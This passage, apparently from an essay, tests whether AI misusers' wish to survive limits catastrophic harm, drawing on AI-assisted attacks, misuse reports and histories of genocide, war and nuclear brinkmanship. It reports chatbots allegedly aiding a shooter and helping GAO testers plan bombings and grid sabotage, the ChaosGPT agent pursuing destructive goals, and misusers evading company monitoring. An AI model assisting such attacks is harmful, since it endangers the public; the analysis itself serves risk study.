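On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the fireworks and fuel inside it exploded. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him only publicly available information, along with warnings about harmful activities. In notes that police released, he denied that the attack was terrorism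 and called it a "wake up call" to a country that he said pays attention only to spectacles and violence. He was willing to die, but he wanted an audience, as Bartkus apparently did a few months later.

The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and wounded six. According to evidence that Florida's attorney general gathered, the accused student asked ChatGPT when and where he could cause the most casualties, and it answered. If a court accepts that evidence, he was among the minority of attackers who want to kill as many people as possible. In April 2026 the attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which denies responsibility. AFP's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) sets out the legal arguments.

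A criminal investigation into OpenAI was widened to cover a double murder. Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI faces criminal investigation after murder suspect asked ChatGPT*, reports that prosecutors charged a man with killing his roommate and the roommate's girlfriend. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and then wrote "How would they find out". A person who asks that hopes to get away with it, which is strong evidence that he wants to go on living among other people.

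Refusals by chatbots probably don't explain why there are so few such cases. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning a mass-casualty bombing and the sabotage of the power grid. All four helped (Meyer, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, November 2026). The test measured what the chatbots would provide, not how many people want it. But hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots, so if the chatbots will help, the shortage of known bombers is some evidence that few people want to carry out a bombing. That evidence is limited because someone with a plan must still find materials, build a device and go through with the attack.

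### ChaosGPT

At least one person has told an AI system to destroy humanity. In April 2023, an anonymous user set up a copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's models work through a task in repeated steps, and called it ChaosGPT. Its other four goals were to establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, settled on a Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1961 and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to hand some of the research to another AI agent, which refused. Twitter suspended the account within weeks, and nothing else came of it.

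ChaosGPT's goals included both destroying humanity and controlling it, which are incompatible, and the user posted a video of the attempt, so it was probably a joke or a stunt. That is somewhat reassuring about the user's motives, but it exposes a gap in the self-interest argument. Step 1 assumes that people direct an AI towards their own ends, but someone who types an instruction as a joke does not want the result, and the AI may carry it out anyway. ChaosGPT was harmless because the models of 2023 were poor at long tasks. If a far more capable agent had taken the same instruction literally, the harm would have counted as misuse through recklessness, and the user's wish to stay alive would not have limited it.

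Honest survey answers as extreme as the instruction given to ChaosGPT are hard to find, but one of the thousands of people who tried Auto-GPT gave that instruction within weeks of the tool becoming available.

### What the reports miss

For ordinary misuse, the evidence supports step 2 well. Nearly everyone in the companies' reports wanted something from other people, such as their money, secrets or obedience. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* found that most of the people the company caught were fitting AI into the way they already worked. So the typical misuser of AI resembles the typical criminal or spy from before AI, and is about as unlikely to want human extinction.

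The zero in the last row of the table is much weaker evidence. The companies decide what to publish, which could bias the reports either way. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and a plot to kill millions would be notable, so its absence is some evidence that Anthropic found none. But a company might keep such a case quiet while police investigate, or because it was embarrassing. The Palm Springs and Florida cases became public through police and prosecutors. OpenAI identified the Florida suspect's account only after it heard about the shooting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026).

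The companies also can't see what people do elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misusers may use different AI models at different points in an operation, in which case each company sees only part of it. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without a company watching. Mali's surveillance system already runs this way, and closing the consultant's account did not switch it off. A patient person planning mass murder has more reason than a fraudster to work this way.

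The chance that a company's reports would include someone who wants to destroy civilization depends heavily on how many such users the company notices. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and one in a million of them, or 800 people, would destroy civilization if they could. If a tenth of them ever asked the chatbot for help, and the company noticed half of those and published a tenth of the cases it noticed, its reports should contain about four such cases, with only a 2 per cent chance of containing none. If the company noticed only a tenth of them because the rest disguised their requests, it would publish about 0.8 cases on average, and the chance of finding none would be 45 per cent. These fractions are invented, and nobody outside the companies has good figures to replace them.

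The record is also short. OpenAI began publishing these reports in early 2024, and models that could carry out most of a computer break-in by themselves came later. Pilots have deliberately crashed airliners so rarely since 1980 that a three-year record would have had about a two-in-three chance of including no such crash, and someone relying on it might have concluded that pilots never crash planes on purpose.

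## What the record of genocide, mass killing and war shows about limits

Companies have published reports on AI misuse for less than three years, but historians have some record of governments killing civilians going back more than two thousand years. Most of the leaders responsible wanted to live and expected their own group to live too, so step 2 of the self-interest argument fits them well. Their record is therefore evidence of how much a leader's wish to survive and rule protects everyone else.

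### Counting the dead

The political scientist R. J. Rummel used the word "democide" for the killing of people by their own or another government outside combat. It covers massacres, executions and deaths in labour camps as well as genocide. He first estimated that governments killed 174 million people this way during the twentieth century, and later raised the total to 262 million, about six times the number he counted as killed in combat.

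Two revisions account for the whole increase, which is a third of the final total. The blog post *The 20th century’s Bloodiest “Megamurderers” according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) describes one from 2005, when Rummel counted 38 million deaths in China's famine of 1958 to 1962 as democide. He had counted none before, and the change moved Mao Zedong ahead of Stalin in his ranking. He also added 50 million deaths under colonial rule, where he had previously counted 870,000.

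Rummel collected published estimates for each episode, chose a low, a middle and a high figure, and added them up. His totals are only as reliable as those estimates, which range from careful population studies to exiles' guesses. He admitted that his figures for Mexico were little better than informed guesses. His total for the Soviet Union, about 62 million, is far above what most historians have accepted since the Soviet archives opened. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff, who reviewed his work critically in 1996, also compares his broad definition with the narrower definition of genocide.

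*Final Solutions* (Valentino, 2013) puts the number of civilians killed in the century's genocides and mass killings at 60 million to 150 million. Even the low end is far above the second row of the damage scale, although it combines many separate episodes over a hundred years.

Single episodes are easier to compare by the share of the world's population they killed. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) lists 565 conflicts since the first century that killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. By their middle estimates, the First World War killed 0.9 per cent of the world's population and the Second World War 3.2 per cent. Their highest figure is 19 per cent, for the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period in the third century, which would pass Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for civilizational devastation.

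That figure is doubtful. Estimates for early Chinese wars often rely on falls in the official count of taxpayers, but the count also falls when a government loses control of its provinces and can no longer collect taxes there. For this reason, Cirillo and Taleb think the usual estimate of 13 million deaths in the eighth-century An Lushan rebellion could be ten times too high. The Three Kingdoms wars also lasted for decades, during which many people were born.

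### How much of the targeted group died

None of these governments was trying to kill everyone in the world, so the share of its intended victims that each one killed is a better test of the effect of motives than the share of the world's population it killed. The figures below are approximate, and historians dispute several of them.

| Episode | Deaths | Share of world population | Share of the group |
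|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust, 1941–45 | 6 million | 0.3% | Two-thirds of Europe's Jews |
| Rwanda, 1994 | At least 500,000 | 0.01% | Three-quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi |
| German South West Africa, 1904–08 | 65,000 Herero | 0.004% | 80% of the Herero |
| Soviet Great Terror, 1937–38 | 700,000 executed | 0.03% | 0.4% of the Soviet population |

The Herero, a cattle-herding people in what is now Namibia, rose against German colonial rule in 1904. General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert and ordered his soldiers to shoot any Herero man found inside the colony, armed or not, and to drive out the women and children. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had objected that the colony needed the Herero as herders and labourers. Berlin withdrew the order after about two months, and the army put survivors to work in camps, where many more died. The need for labour saved some lives, as the self-interest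 argument predicts, but only after most of the Herero were dead or dying.

German officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 listed 11 million Jews as targets, including those of Britain, Ireland and Switzerland, which Germany never conquered. The Germans killed about 90 per cent of the Jews in Poland, which they ruled directly. In Denmark, where ordinary people ferried most of the country's Jews to Sweden in October 1943, fewer than 2 per cent died. The killers' motive was the same in both places, so the difference must come from what they were able to do. In Rwanda, the killing stopped because a mainly Tutsi rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, defeated the government after about 100 days.

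In these three campaigns, the killers' motives determined whom they targeted but did little to limit how many they killed. In the Great Terror, by contrast, Stalin's police had quotas for arrests and executions, and the terror was meant to frighten the population into continuing to work and obey. A government that kills some members of a group to control the rest has a reason to stop, but one that wants the group gone, or wants its land, does not. So a targeted group's protection depends on whether the killers want something that only its members can give them, not on whether they want other people to survive.

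### Killing as a means to an end

In *Final Solutions*, Valentino thinks hatred between groups, discrimination and undemocratic government matter much less to mass killing than is usually believed. In his account, a small group of powerful leaders starts a mass killing as a political or military strategy, often without the active support of the wider society. Stanton's review, which has the same title, summarises Valentino as saying that mass killing is a rational choice by elites who want to gain or keep power and see a threat to it.

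This supports the self-interest argument. If leaders kill to achieve something else, they want to live to enjoy it and have no reason to kill more people than it requires. The order of events sometimes fits this view too. Nazi Germany tried to force Jews to emigrate, and in 1940 considered shipping them to Madagascar, before it decided to kill them all. If mass killing is a strategy, making it unnecessary or damaging to the leaders could also prevent it.

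But some killing went on even though it hurt the killers. In September 1942 the German military commander in occupied Poland protested that removing Jewish workers would damage war production. The deportations continued, and he soon lost his post. In November 1943, when Germany was retreating in the east and short of labour, German police and SS men shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin district in two days. Many of the prisoners had been making uniforms and other goods for the war. The Rwandan government also kept using soldiers and militias to kill civilians while the rebel army was taking the country.

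Valentino's account can explain some of this. The SS feared revolts after uprisings at two death camps, and Nazi leaders believed that Jews were behind the war against Germany, so they saw the killing as part of winning it. Rwanda's leaders claimed that Tutsi civilians were helping the rebels. People who believe such things can act rationally on those beliefs and still do themselves serious harm. This weakens the reassurance, because the self-interest argument holds only if leaders' beliefs about their interests are roughly accurate.

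Self-interest sometimes changed policy. About two million Soviet prisoners of war died in German hands in the first eight months after the invasion of 1941, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. When Germany ran short of workers, it began sending prisoners to its factories and mines, and fewer of them died. Self-interest therefore protected the prisoners to some extent, but only after those two million deaths.

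### Deaths that leaders accepted or ignored

The leaders in these cases did not regard the people they killed as essential. Mao's government needed China's farmers, yet far more of them died. In the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, it forced them into huge communes and moved millions from the fields to steel-making and building projects. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The state based its share of the grain on those reports, which left villages with too little to eat, and it kept exporting grain. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar views, which gave officials even more reason to hide the truth.

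Estimates of deaths in the Great Leap Forward famine run from about 15 million to 45 million, or between 2 and 7 per cent of China's population. Nobody had chosen these people as victims. Mao wanted them to grow grain and build an industrial power, so by the self-interest argument they should have been fairly safe.

Historians disagree about how much Mao knew about the famine. Rummel originally left it out of his count because he thought subordinates had misled Mao, who changed course when he found out. Rummel added it after a biography, which many China scholars dispute, convinced him that Mao had known and not cared. The same number of people died whether Mao was ignorant or indifferent. If a ruler caused a similar famine by having an AI run the economy, either case would count as misuse, because the definition includes recklessness.

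From 1961 the government imported grain, took less from the villages and let farmers work private plots again, and the famine ended. Leaders who depend on a population have a reason to reverse a policy that is destroying it, which probably puts some limit on deaths of this kind. This limit applies only if the harm is slow enough to notice and possible to undo. A famine meets both conditions, but a released virus might not.

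In such a disaster, an AI system could tell the ruler the true size of the harvest, but that would not make the ruler care about the victims. A system that collected the grain would replace the local officials, some of whom had hidden food for their villages.

### How large wars can get

Wars also kill far more people than anyone intended when they began. Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that the sizes of wars follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most wars are fairly small but a few are so large that they account for a big share of all war deaths.

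Clauset (2019) uses people's heights to explain the idea in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. If Americans' heights followed this kind of distribution but had the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured people at random would meet thousands of tiny ones and might conclude that giants did not exist.

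Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only battle deaths. In the curve he fitted to the larger wars, the chance that a war kills at least x people is proportional to x^−0.53. A tenfold increase in size therefore makes a war only about 3.4 times rarer, compared with roughly 25 times for a terrorist attack. If the pattern for wars continues, there is a 43 per cent chance of at least one war in the next century with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million.

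The absence of such a war since 1945 is weak evidence that leaders have become more careful. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the likelihood of a large war had changed over two centuries and found no sign that it had. In his simulations, a period as peaceful as 1940 to 2003 occurred by chance 62 per cent of the time. Statisticians at the University of Oslo reached partly different conclusions from the same data.

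The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no decline. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimated a 13 per cent chance that a war in the next 100 years will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. He thinks leaders who don't want to lose make a series of decisions that each look reasonable and perhaps reversible, but that together can end in a catastrophe nobody wanted.

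In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how the fighting changed from year to year in wars between 1946 and 2008. Large wars became large mostly because the fighting intensified, not just because they lasted longer. A tenfold rise in deaths from one year to the next was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, which limited their size, but the model that best matches the history of wars between states has no such tendency. This part of the data included only 22 wars between states, so that difference is less certain.

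Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the average death toll of large conflicts is about twice the average in their records, with both scaled to today's population. The curve they first fitted was so heavy-tailed that its average was infinite, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore adjusted the curve to stop at the world's population. The adjusted average is higher than the recorded one because the record is short and the rarest and worst wars that the curve allows have not yet occurred.

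### Why the curves cannot be stretched to extinction

Such a curve can be extended to a war that kills everyone alive. The forum post *How bad could a war get?* does this with Braumoeller's figures, which give any new war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. If a new war starts every two years, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1.2 per cent. The post also gives several reasons to doubt this calculation, including that there have been few large wars and that their death tolls are uncertain.

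Other curves fit the same wars about as well but give very different chances of extinction. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco fitted 111 types of curve to the years with the most combatant deaths. One like Richardson's gave a 0.0122 per cent chance of extinction each year, another that fitted very slightly better gave exactly zero, and the median was about 6 in 100 trillion. The person who made the original forum estimate accepted that it had been too high, but replied that a risk of once in 15 trillion years could not be right for a world with over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vasco answered that his figure was only a starting point based on past wars. The data can't settle the matter, because the curves fit past wars about equally well and differ only in the chances they give to wars that haven't happened.

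Richardson's curve also can't hold at every scale. As Vasco points out, it implies that a war that has killed 8 billion people is as likely to reach 80 billion deaths as one that has killed 800 million is to reach 8 billion. Since 80 billion deaths are impossible, the curve must bend down somewhere, but the record doesn't show where. It might bend well before extinction, because a war needs soldiers, commanders and supplies, and would probably stop once most of the people fighting it were dead. A weapon that spread on its own could keep killing after that.

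Clauset calculated that a war with a billion battle deaths has a median waiting time of 1,339 years, but he told Nautilus, for *Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, that nobody should use such figures as predictions. He meant the calculation as a test of whether the processes that produce wars have always been the same. They can't have been, since the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800. If weapons changed those processes before, AI could change them again, so the historical pattern is a poor guide that could overstate or understate future risk.

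### The people who did the killing

No government that carried out a genocide had an easy way to kill everyone. Each also needed the help of thousands of people who could have refused, so the record shows the combined effect of three limits: what leaders wanted, what their weapons could do and what their followers would agree to.

Individual refusal was a weak limit when the victims were outsiders. Before a massacre in Poland in July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion told his men that the older ones could be excused if they did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of those chosen to shoot found a way to avoid it, before or during the massacre. The battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

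Refusal by whole institutions made more difference. Hungary's government, though allied with Germany, resisted demands to deport its Jews until German troops occupied the country in March 1944. Hungarian police then helped deport about 440,000 people in eight weeks. Hungary's head of state ordered a halt in July, before most of Budapest's Jews had been deported, and the small German staff in charge could not continue without the police.

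The number of helpers a killer needs also depends on the method. In Rwanda, where many killers used machetes, about 200,000 people may have taken part in killing at least 500,000, an average of two or three victims each. At the Treblinka death camp, about 30 SS men and 120 guards killed around 800,000 people in little more than a year, or over 5,000 each. These figures leave out the police who filled the trains, the railway workers who ran them and the prisoners whom the guards forced to work. Still, organisation and machinery had already replaced many of the people who might have refused.

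AI could remove most of the other limits. With reliable versions of today's surveillance systems and self-targeting drones, a ruler would need few officials to draw up lists and few soldiers to kill. The killing could also be over before an army like the one that ended the Rwandan genocide could arrive. An AI might refuse to take part, and a well-trained one might refuse more consistently than Browning's policemen did, but a ruler who controls the system can retrain it.

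Replacing human helpers with machines might matter most when a ruler turns on his own population. Soldiers who will shoot foreigners or a despised minority often won't shoot a crowd that could include their relatives. In Manila in 1986, troops sent to put down an uprising did not fire on the crowds, and President Marcos fled. Anyone who wanted to kill every human would need an army willing to kill its own families, and no such army has existed. An obedient machine army would have no families, so only the ruler's own motives could prevent the killing.

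The record gives some evidence about how rarely people aim to kill all of humanity. If historians listed 100 campaigns of mass killing since 1900 (an invented round number) and none had that aim, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 such campaigns do, as long as the cases were a fair sample. But the leaders of these campaigns had all risen to command a state or an army, which is hard to do without wanting power over the living. If AI let one person kill on that scale without first winning followers, perpetrators would no longer be selected in this way. The closest historical parallel is a leader with nuclear weapons, who needs far fewer helpers than the leader of a genocide but still had to win power first.

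## What leaders chose when defeat or nuclear war was near

In October 1962 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba, which housed Soviet missiles, came close to a war that could have killed hundreds of millions of people. Many of their letters and minutes from that month are now public. Memoirs and later interviews add detail but are less reliable, because the people remembering knew how the crisis had ended and often had a reputation to defend. This matters most for Fidel Castro, who argued for the rest of his life about what he had asked Khrushchev to do.

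### Castro's letter of 26 October

The Soviet Union had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba to deter an American invasion. President Kennedy announced their discovery on 22 October, and the US Navy began blocking further military shipments two days later. By the night of 26 October, Castro expected an American attack within one to three days. In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, he told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he thought an air strike was more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them launch the first nuclear strike, and that would be the moment to "eliminate this danger forever". He called this solution harsh and terrible but saw no other.

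Khrushchev read this as a proposal to strike first. He replied on 30 October that the proposal was wrong because it would start a thermonuclear world war, in which the Cuban people would perish "heroically" (Khrushchev and Castro, 1962, *Cuban Missile Crisis*). The next day, Castro told the Soviet ambassador, Alekseev, that he had been misunderstood or badly translated. He said he had meant a strike only after an attack on Cuba, when Soviet soldiers would be dying alongside Cubans. Alekseev reported answering that the translation was correct and that Moscow had understood the condition (Alekseev, 1962, *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*). Thirty years later, at a conference in Havana, Alekseev blamed the confusion partly on his own imperfect Spanish.

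The Russian copy that Castro sent to Moscow, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (Castro, 1962), differs slightly from the other version. Its wording is milder where Castro suggests that the moment would be right for "considering" the elimination of the danger. But one sentence gives the trigger as an attack on Cuba, not a successful invasion as in the other version. Neither text supports Khrushchev's later recollection, in Time's *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, that Castro wanted a pre-emptive strike to save the missiles from being destroyed. Castro was asking for a nuclear attack on the United States if it invaded Cuba.

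Castro also wrote to Khrushchev on 31 October that he had known a nuclear war would annihilate the Cubans, and that this had not led him to ask for the missiles' removal, according to dwkcommentaries' summary of the Havana conference record, *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*. In 1992 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, asked him whether he would have recommended using the nuclear weapons in Cuba. Castro said he would have agreed to it, and that the war would have ended in utter disaster for Cuba, the Soviet Union and the rest of the world (McNamara, *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arms Control Today, 2002). By 2010 he had changed his mind, telling a journalist, "It wasn't worth it all" (AFP, *Castro regrets moves in 1962 missile crisis*, 2010).

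Castro wanted Cuba and its revolution to survive, so he was not omnicidal. But the historians whose book the National Security Archive (2018) describes think the Cubans believed they were doomed whatever they did. That put him close to the cornered ruler in the earlier calculation, whose only remaining reason not to escalate is that others would die. Castro gave some weight to those deaths, but he seems to have thought that the United States would start a nuclear war anyway and that holding back would therefore save nobody.

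The self-interest argument offers little reassurance about someone in this state of mind. The missiles stayed on the ground partly because Castro could not fire them. Khrushchev assured Kennedy that Soviet officers controlled them and would fire only on orders from Moscow.

### Why Khrushchev and Kennedy drew back

Khrushchev explained his reasons to Czechoslovak visitors in the Kremlin on the day he answered Castro. The Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962) record him as "completely aghast" at Castro's proposal. He said a first strike could not disarm the United States, because some missiles were hidden underground or on submarines, and millions would die in the Soviet Union too. In his view, only someone ignorant of nuclear war, or blinded by revolutionary passion like Castro, could propose it. He had told Castro that communists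 fought "not in order to die" but to win.

Khrushchev's reasons are the ones the self-interest argument would predict. He was also justifying the withdrawal to allies who might see it as surrender, so he had reason to stress how terrible the alternative was. But he had already announced the withdrawal and accepted the humiliation before he gave this explanation.

Khrushchev could retreat more easily than Castro could. The Soviet Union would survive without missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy promised not to invade the island if they were removed. (Kennedy also secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.) Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had told Kennedy that Khrushchev cared most about being able to say he had saved Cuba. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power two years later, and he spent his last years in guarded retirement. A ruler who expected execution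 might have found it harder to back down.

Kennedy overruled many of his advisers. When he met them on 21 October, most favoured attacking Cuba over blockading it. Time recounts that General Curtis LeMay of the air force had assured him that the Soviets would not respond. But the general who would have led the air strike admitted that one or two missiles might survive it, and Kennedy chose the blockade. On 27 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended bombing in two days' time and invading a week later. McNamara learned only in 1992 that 162 nuclear warheads had already reached Cuba. Allison writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that the Soviet commander there could have fired the short-range weapons without codes from Moscow. Allison thinks a resulting war might have killed 100 million Americans and more than 100 million Russians.

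Both leaders took a great risk before they backed down. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen reported in his memoirs that the president put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". By the earlier brinkmanship arithmetic, someone who knowingly accepted a one-in-three risk must have valued backing down at less than about 0.67, on a scale where winning is 1 and dying is 0. But Kennedy may have felt less certain of the odds when he chose the blockade than when he looked back on it, and he may also have expected accepting the missiles to lead to a worse crisis later.

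Michael Dobbs, who wrote a history of the Cuban Missile Crisis, thinks the danger came mostly from chance events (WUSF, *On The Brink*, 2008). He believes Kennedy and Khrushchev were practically on the same side by the end. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Khrushchev's orders, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. In a better-known story, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and a fellow officer talked him out of it, but the evidence is contradictory memories. A historian quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* thinks the chance of a nuclear war from that incident was "exceedingly small".

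Others doubt that the crisis was so dangerous. Theodore Voorhees argues, in a passage that History News Network quotes, that both leaders personally controlled every important decision and that neither thought the dispute worth even a conventional war. He accepts that subordinates might have fired by mistake, from fear or out of belligerence. So even on his account, everyone else's safety depended on more than the two leaders' wish to live.

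### Leaders who had already lost

Castro's proposal was never acted on, but Adolf Hitler gave an order that would have ruined his own country. On 19 March 1945, with Allied armies on German soil, he told his officials to destroy the transport, communications, industry and supplies that the enemy could use. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had just warned him that this would deprive Germans of the means to live. According to a letter Speer wrote to him ten days later, Hitler had said that if the war was lost, the nation was lost too, and that there was no need to think about its survival because it had proved the weaker.

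Officials mostly did not carry out Hitler's order to destroy Germany's industry and infrastructure. Speer persuaded Hitler to put him in charge of it, then used that authority to delay. After the war he claimed to have saved German industry. Historians think he exaggerated, since many factory managers, local officials and army officers also saw no sense in destroying what they would soon need. The front also moved so fast that there was often no time for demolition. Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945.

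Hitler wanted his nation to share his fate, and step 2 of the self-interest argument does not cover that wish. The factories survived because thousands of people expected to outlive him. Even a ruler facing certain defeat does not always use a terrible weapon. Hitler had about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun and never used it against Allied troops. Historians disagree about why. German officials wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too and would retaliate, and by 1945 Germany had few aircraft left to deliver its own.

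In the last year of the war, Japanese propaganda called on "the hundred million" to die gloriously rather than surrender. The six members of the Supreme War Council met on 9 August 1945, after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war. Nagasaki was bombed during the meeting, but they were still divided. Three were willing to surrender if Japan could keep its emperor. The other three also wanted Japan to avoid occupation, disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals. According to later accounts, one of these three, the army minister Korechika Anami, asked whether it would not be wondrous for the whole nation to be destroyed like a beautiful flower.

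The demands of Japan's hard-liners suggest that they were gambling on better peace terms rather than seeking national death. They hoped that one very bloody battle on the beaches would make the Americans offer more. Emperor Hirohito broke the deadlock in favour of surrender, and a coup by junior officers failed. In the surrender announcement, Hirohito warned that fighting on would lead to the obliteration of the Japanese nation and "the total extinction of human civilization". This grand language helped him politically by making defeat sound like a service to mankind, but it is still a rare case of a ruler publicly giving human survival as a reason to concede.

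Mao Zedong seemed to speak quite calmly about mass deaths in a nuclear war. At a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, he said that in the worst case a third or perhaps half of the world's 2.7 billion people might die, but the other half would live, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. In time, he said, the population would recover.

Mao's audience found this alarming, and Khrushchev dwelt on it in his memoirs. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so it could not deter an American attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. A leader in that position gains by seeming not to fear the bomb, and Mao had been calling it a paper tiger since 1946. In the same speech he said that China wanted peace to build up its economy. After China got the bomb, it promised never to use it first and kept a small arsenal for decades. These facts suggest that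 the speech was largely bravado. But Mao's government had caused millions of deaths by 1962, so it is hard to dismiss his indifference to mass death as only a pose.

### Plans that accepted hundreds of millions of deaths

Few people consider the American officers who planned nuclear war around 1960 to have been fanatics. McNamara recalled in an interview for the National Security Archive that, under NATO's strategy at the time, a crisis over Berlin might have left only surrender or the use of nuclear force. The American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, called for attacking the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe together, even if China had taken no part in the war.

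Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning as a RAND consultant, recalls in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he drafted a question the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in 1961. It asked how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the US plan for nuclear war were carried out as intended. They answered that 275 million would die at once and a total of 325 million within six months. Asked about other countries, they estimated about 100 million more deaths in Eastern Europe, 100 million from fallout among America's allies in Western Europe, and up to 100 million in neutral countries near the Soviet Union.

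By Ellsberg's account, the Joint Chiefs estimated that the US plan for nuclear war would kill about 600 million people. That was nearly a fifth of the people then alive and would pass Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for civilizational devastation. The estimate left out deaths in the United States from any Soviet reply, and nobody yet knew about nuclear winter. Ellsberg was writing more than half a century later, and the Joint Chiefs' answer has never become public. But the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that the plan would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China, which is similar to Ellsberg's figure for those two countries.

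The planners wanted to deter a Soviet attack, and to destroy Soviet forces if deterrence failed. They did not want those deaths, but they had the casualty estimates and the plan stayed in place. David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, was almost alone among the chiefs in objecting to killing hundreds of millions of Chinese people in a war that might not be theirs. The Kennedy administration later added options that spared China, so officials' scruples did change the plan, but only after it had been in force for more than a year.

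The Soviet Union built a system in the 1980s that comes close to Kahn's doomsday machine. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike had killed the Soviet leaders. According to the journalist David Hoffman and a former Soviet officer, Valery Yarynich, it works roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leaders switch the system on.
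2. Sensors check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shaking, light and radiation.
3. The system checks whether communication with the high command still works.
4. If there have been explosions and the high command is silent, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. On their decision, special rockets fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

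Perimeter's designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, so the last step still needs people, who may refuse. The system also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. If they received a possibly false warning of an American attack, they could switch the system on and hold fire, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning was real. Unlike Kahn's machine, it deterred nobody at first, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

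### The chance of setting fire to the air

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb faced a small risk of killing everyone, though none of them wanted to. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that would fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe soon found reasons why this could not happen.

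Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. A fire in the air can spread only if the reactions release energy faster than the hot gas loses it as radiation. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, and at its smallest the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could get the air that hot. They still wrote that the argument was complex, that it lacked good experimental support and that more work was highly desirable. The report is dated a year after the first nuclear test, but the scientists had also done calculations before the test.

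Arthur Compton, who ran part of the Manhattan Project, gave the novelist Pearl Buck an interview in 1959. She reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. People often repeat this as a limit the project's leaders had agreed on, but no wartime document with the figure is known. Bethe denied that anyone had ever worked with such a probability, saying the calculations showed that ignition was impossible.

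If Compton did reason that way, his limit of three in a million amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. The Second World War killed about 30,000 people a day on average, so by that calculation a bomb that shortened it by a few hours would have been worth the risk. Someone who reasons this way, like Jones's planner, treats extinction as no worse than many deaths at once. But the scientists did look for the danger before they ran the test, and they could check it with known physics. Someone in a hurry to release an AI-designed organism might be unable to do either.

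### Nuclear threats over Ukraine, and AI advisers

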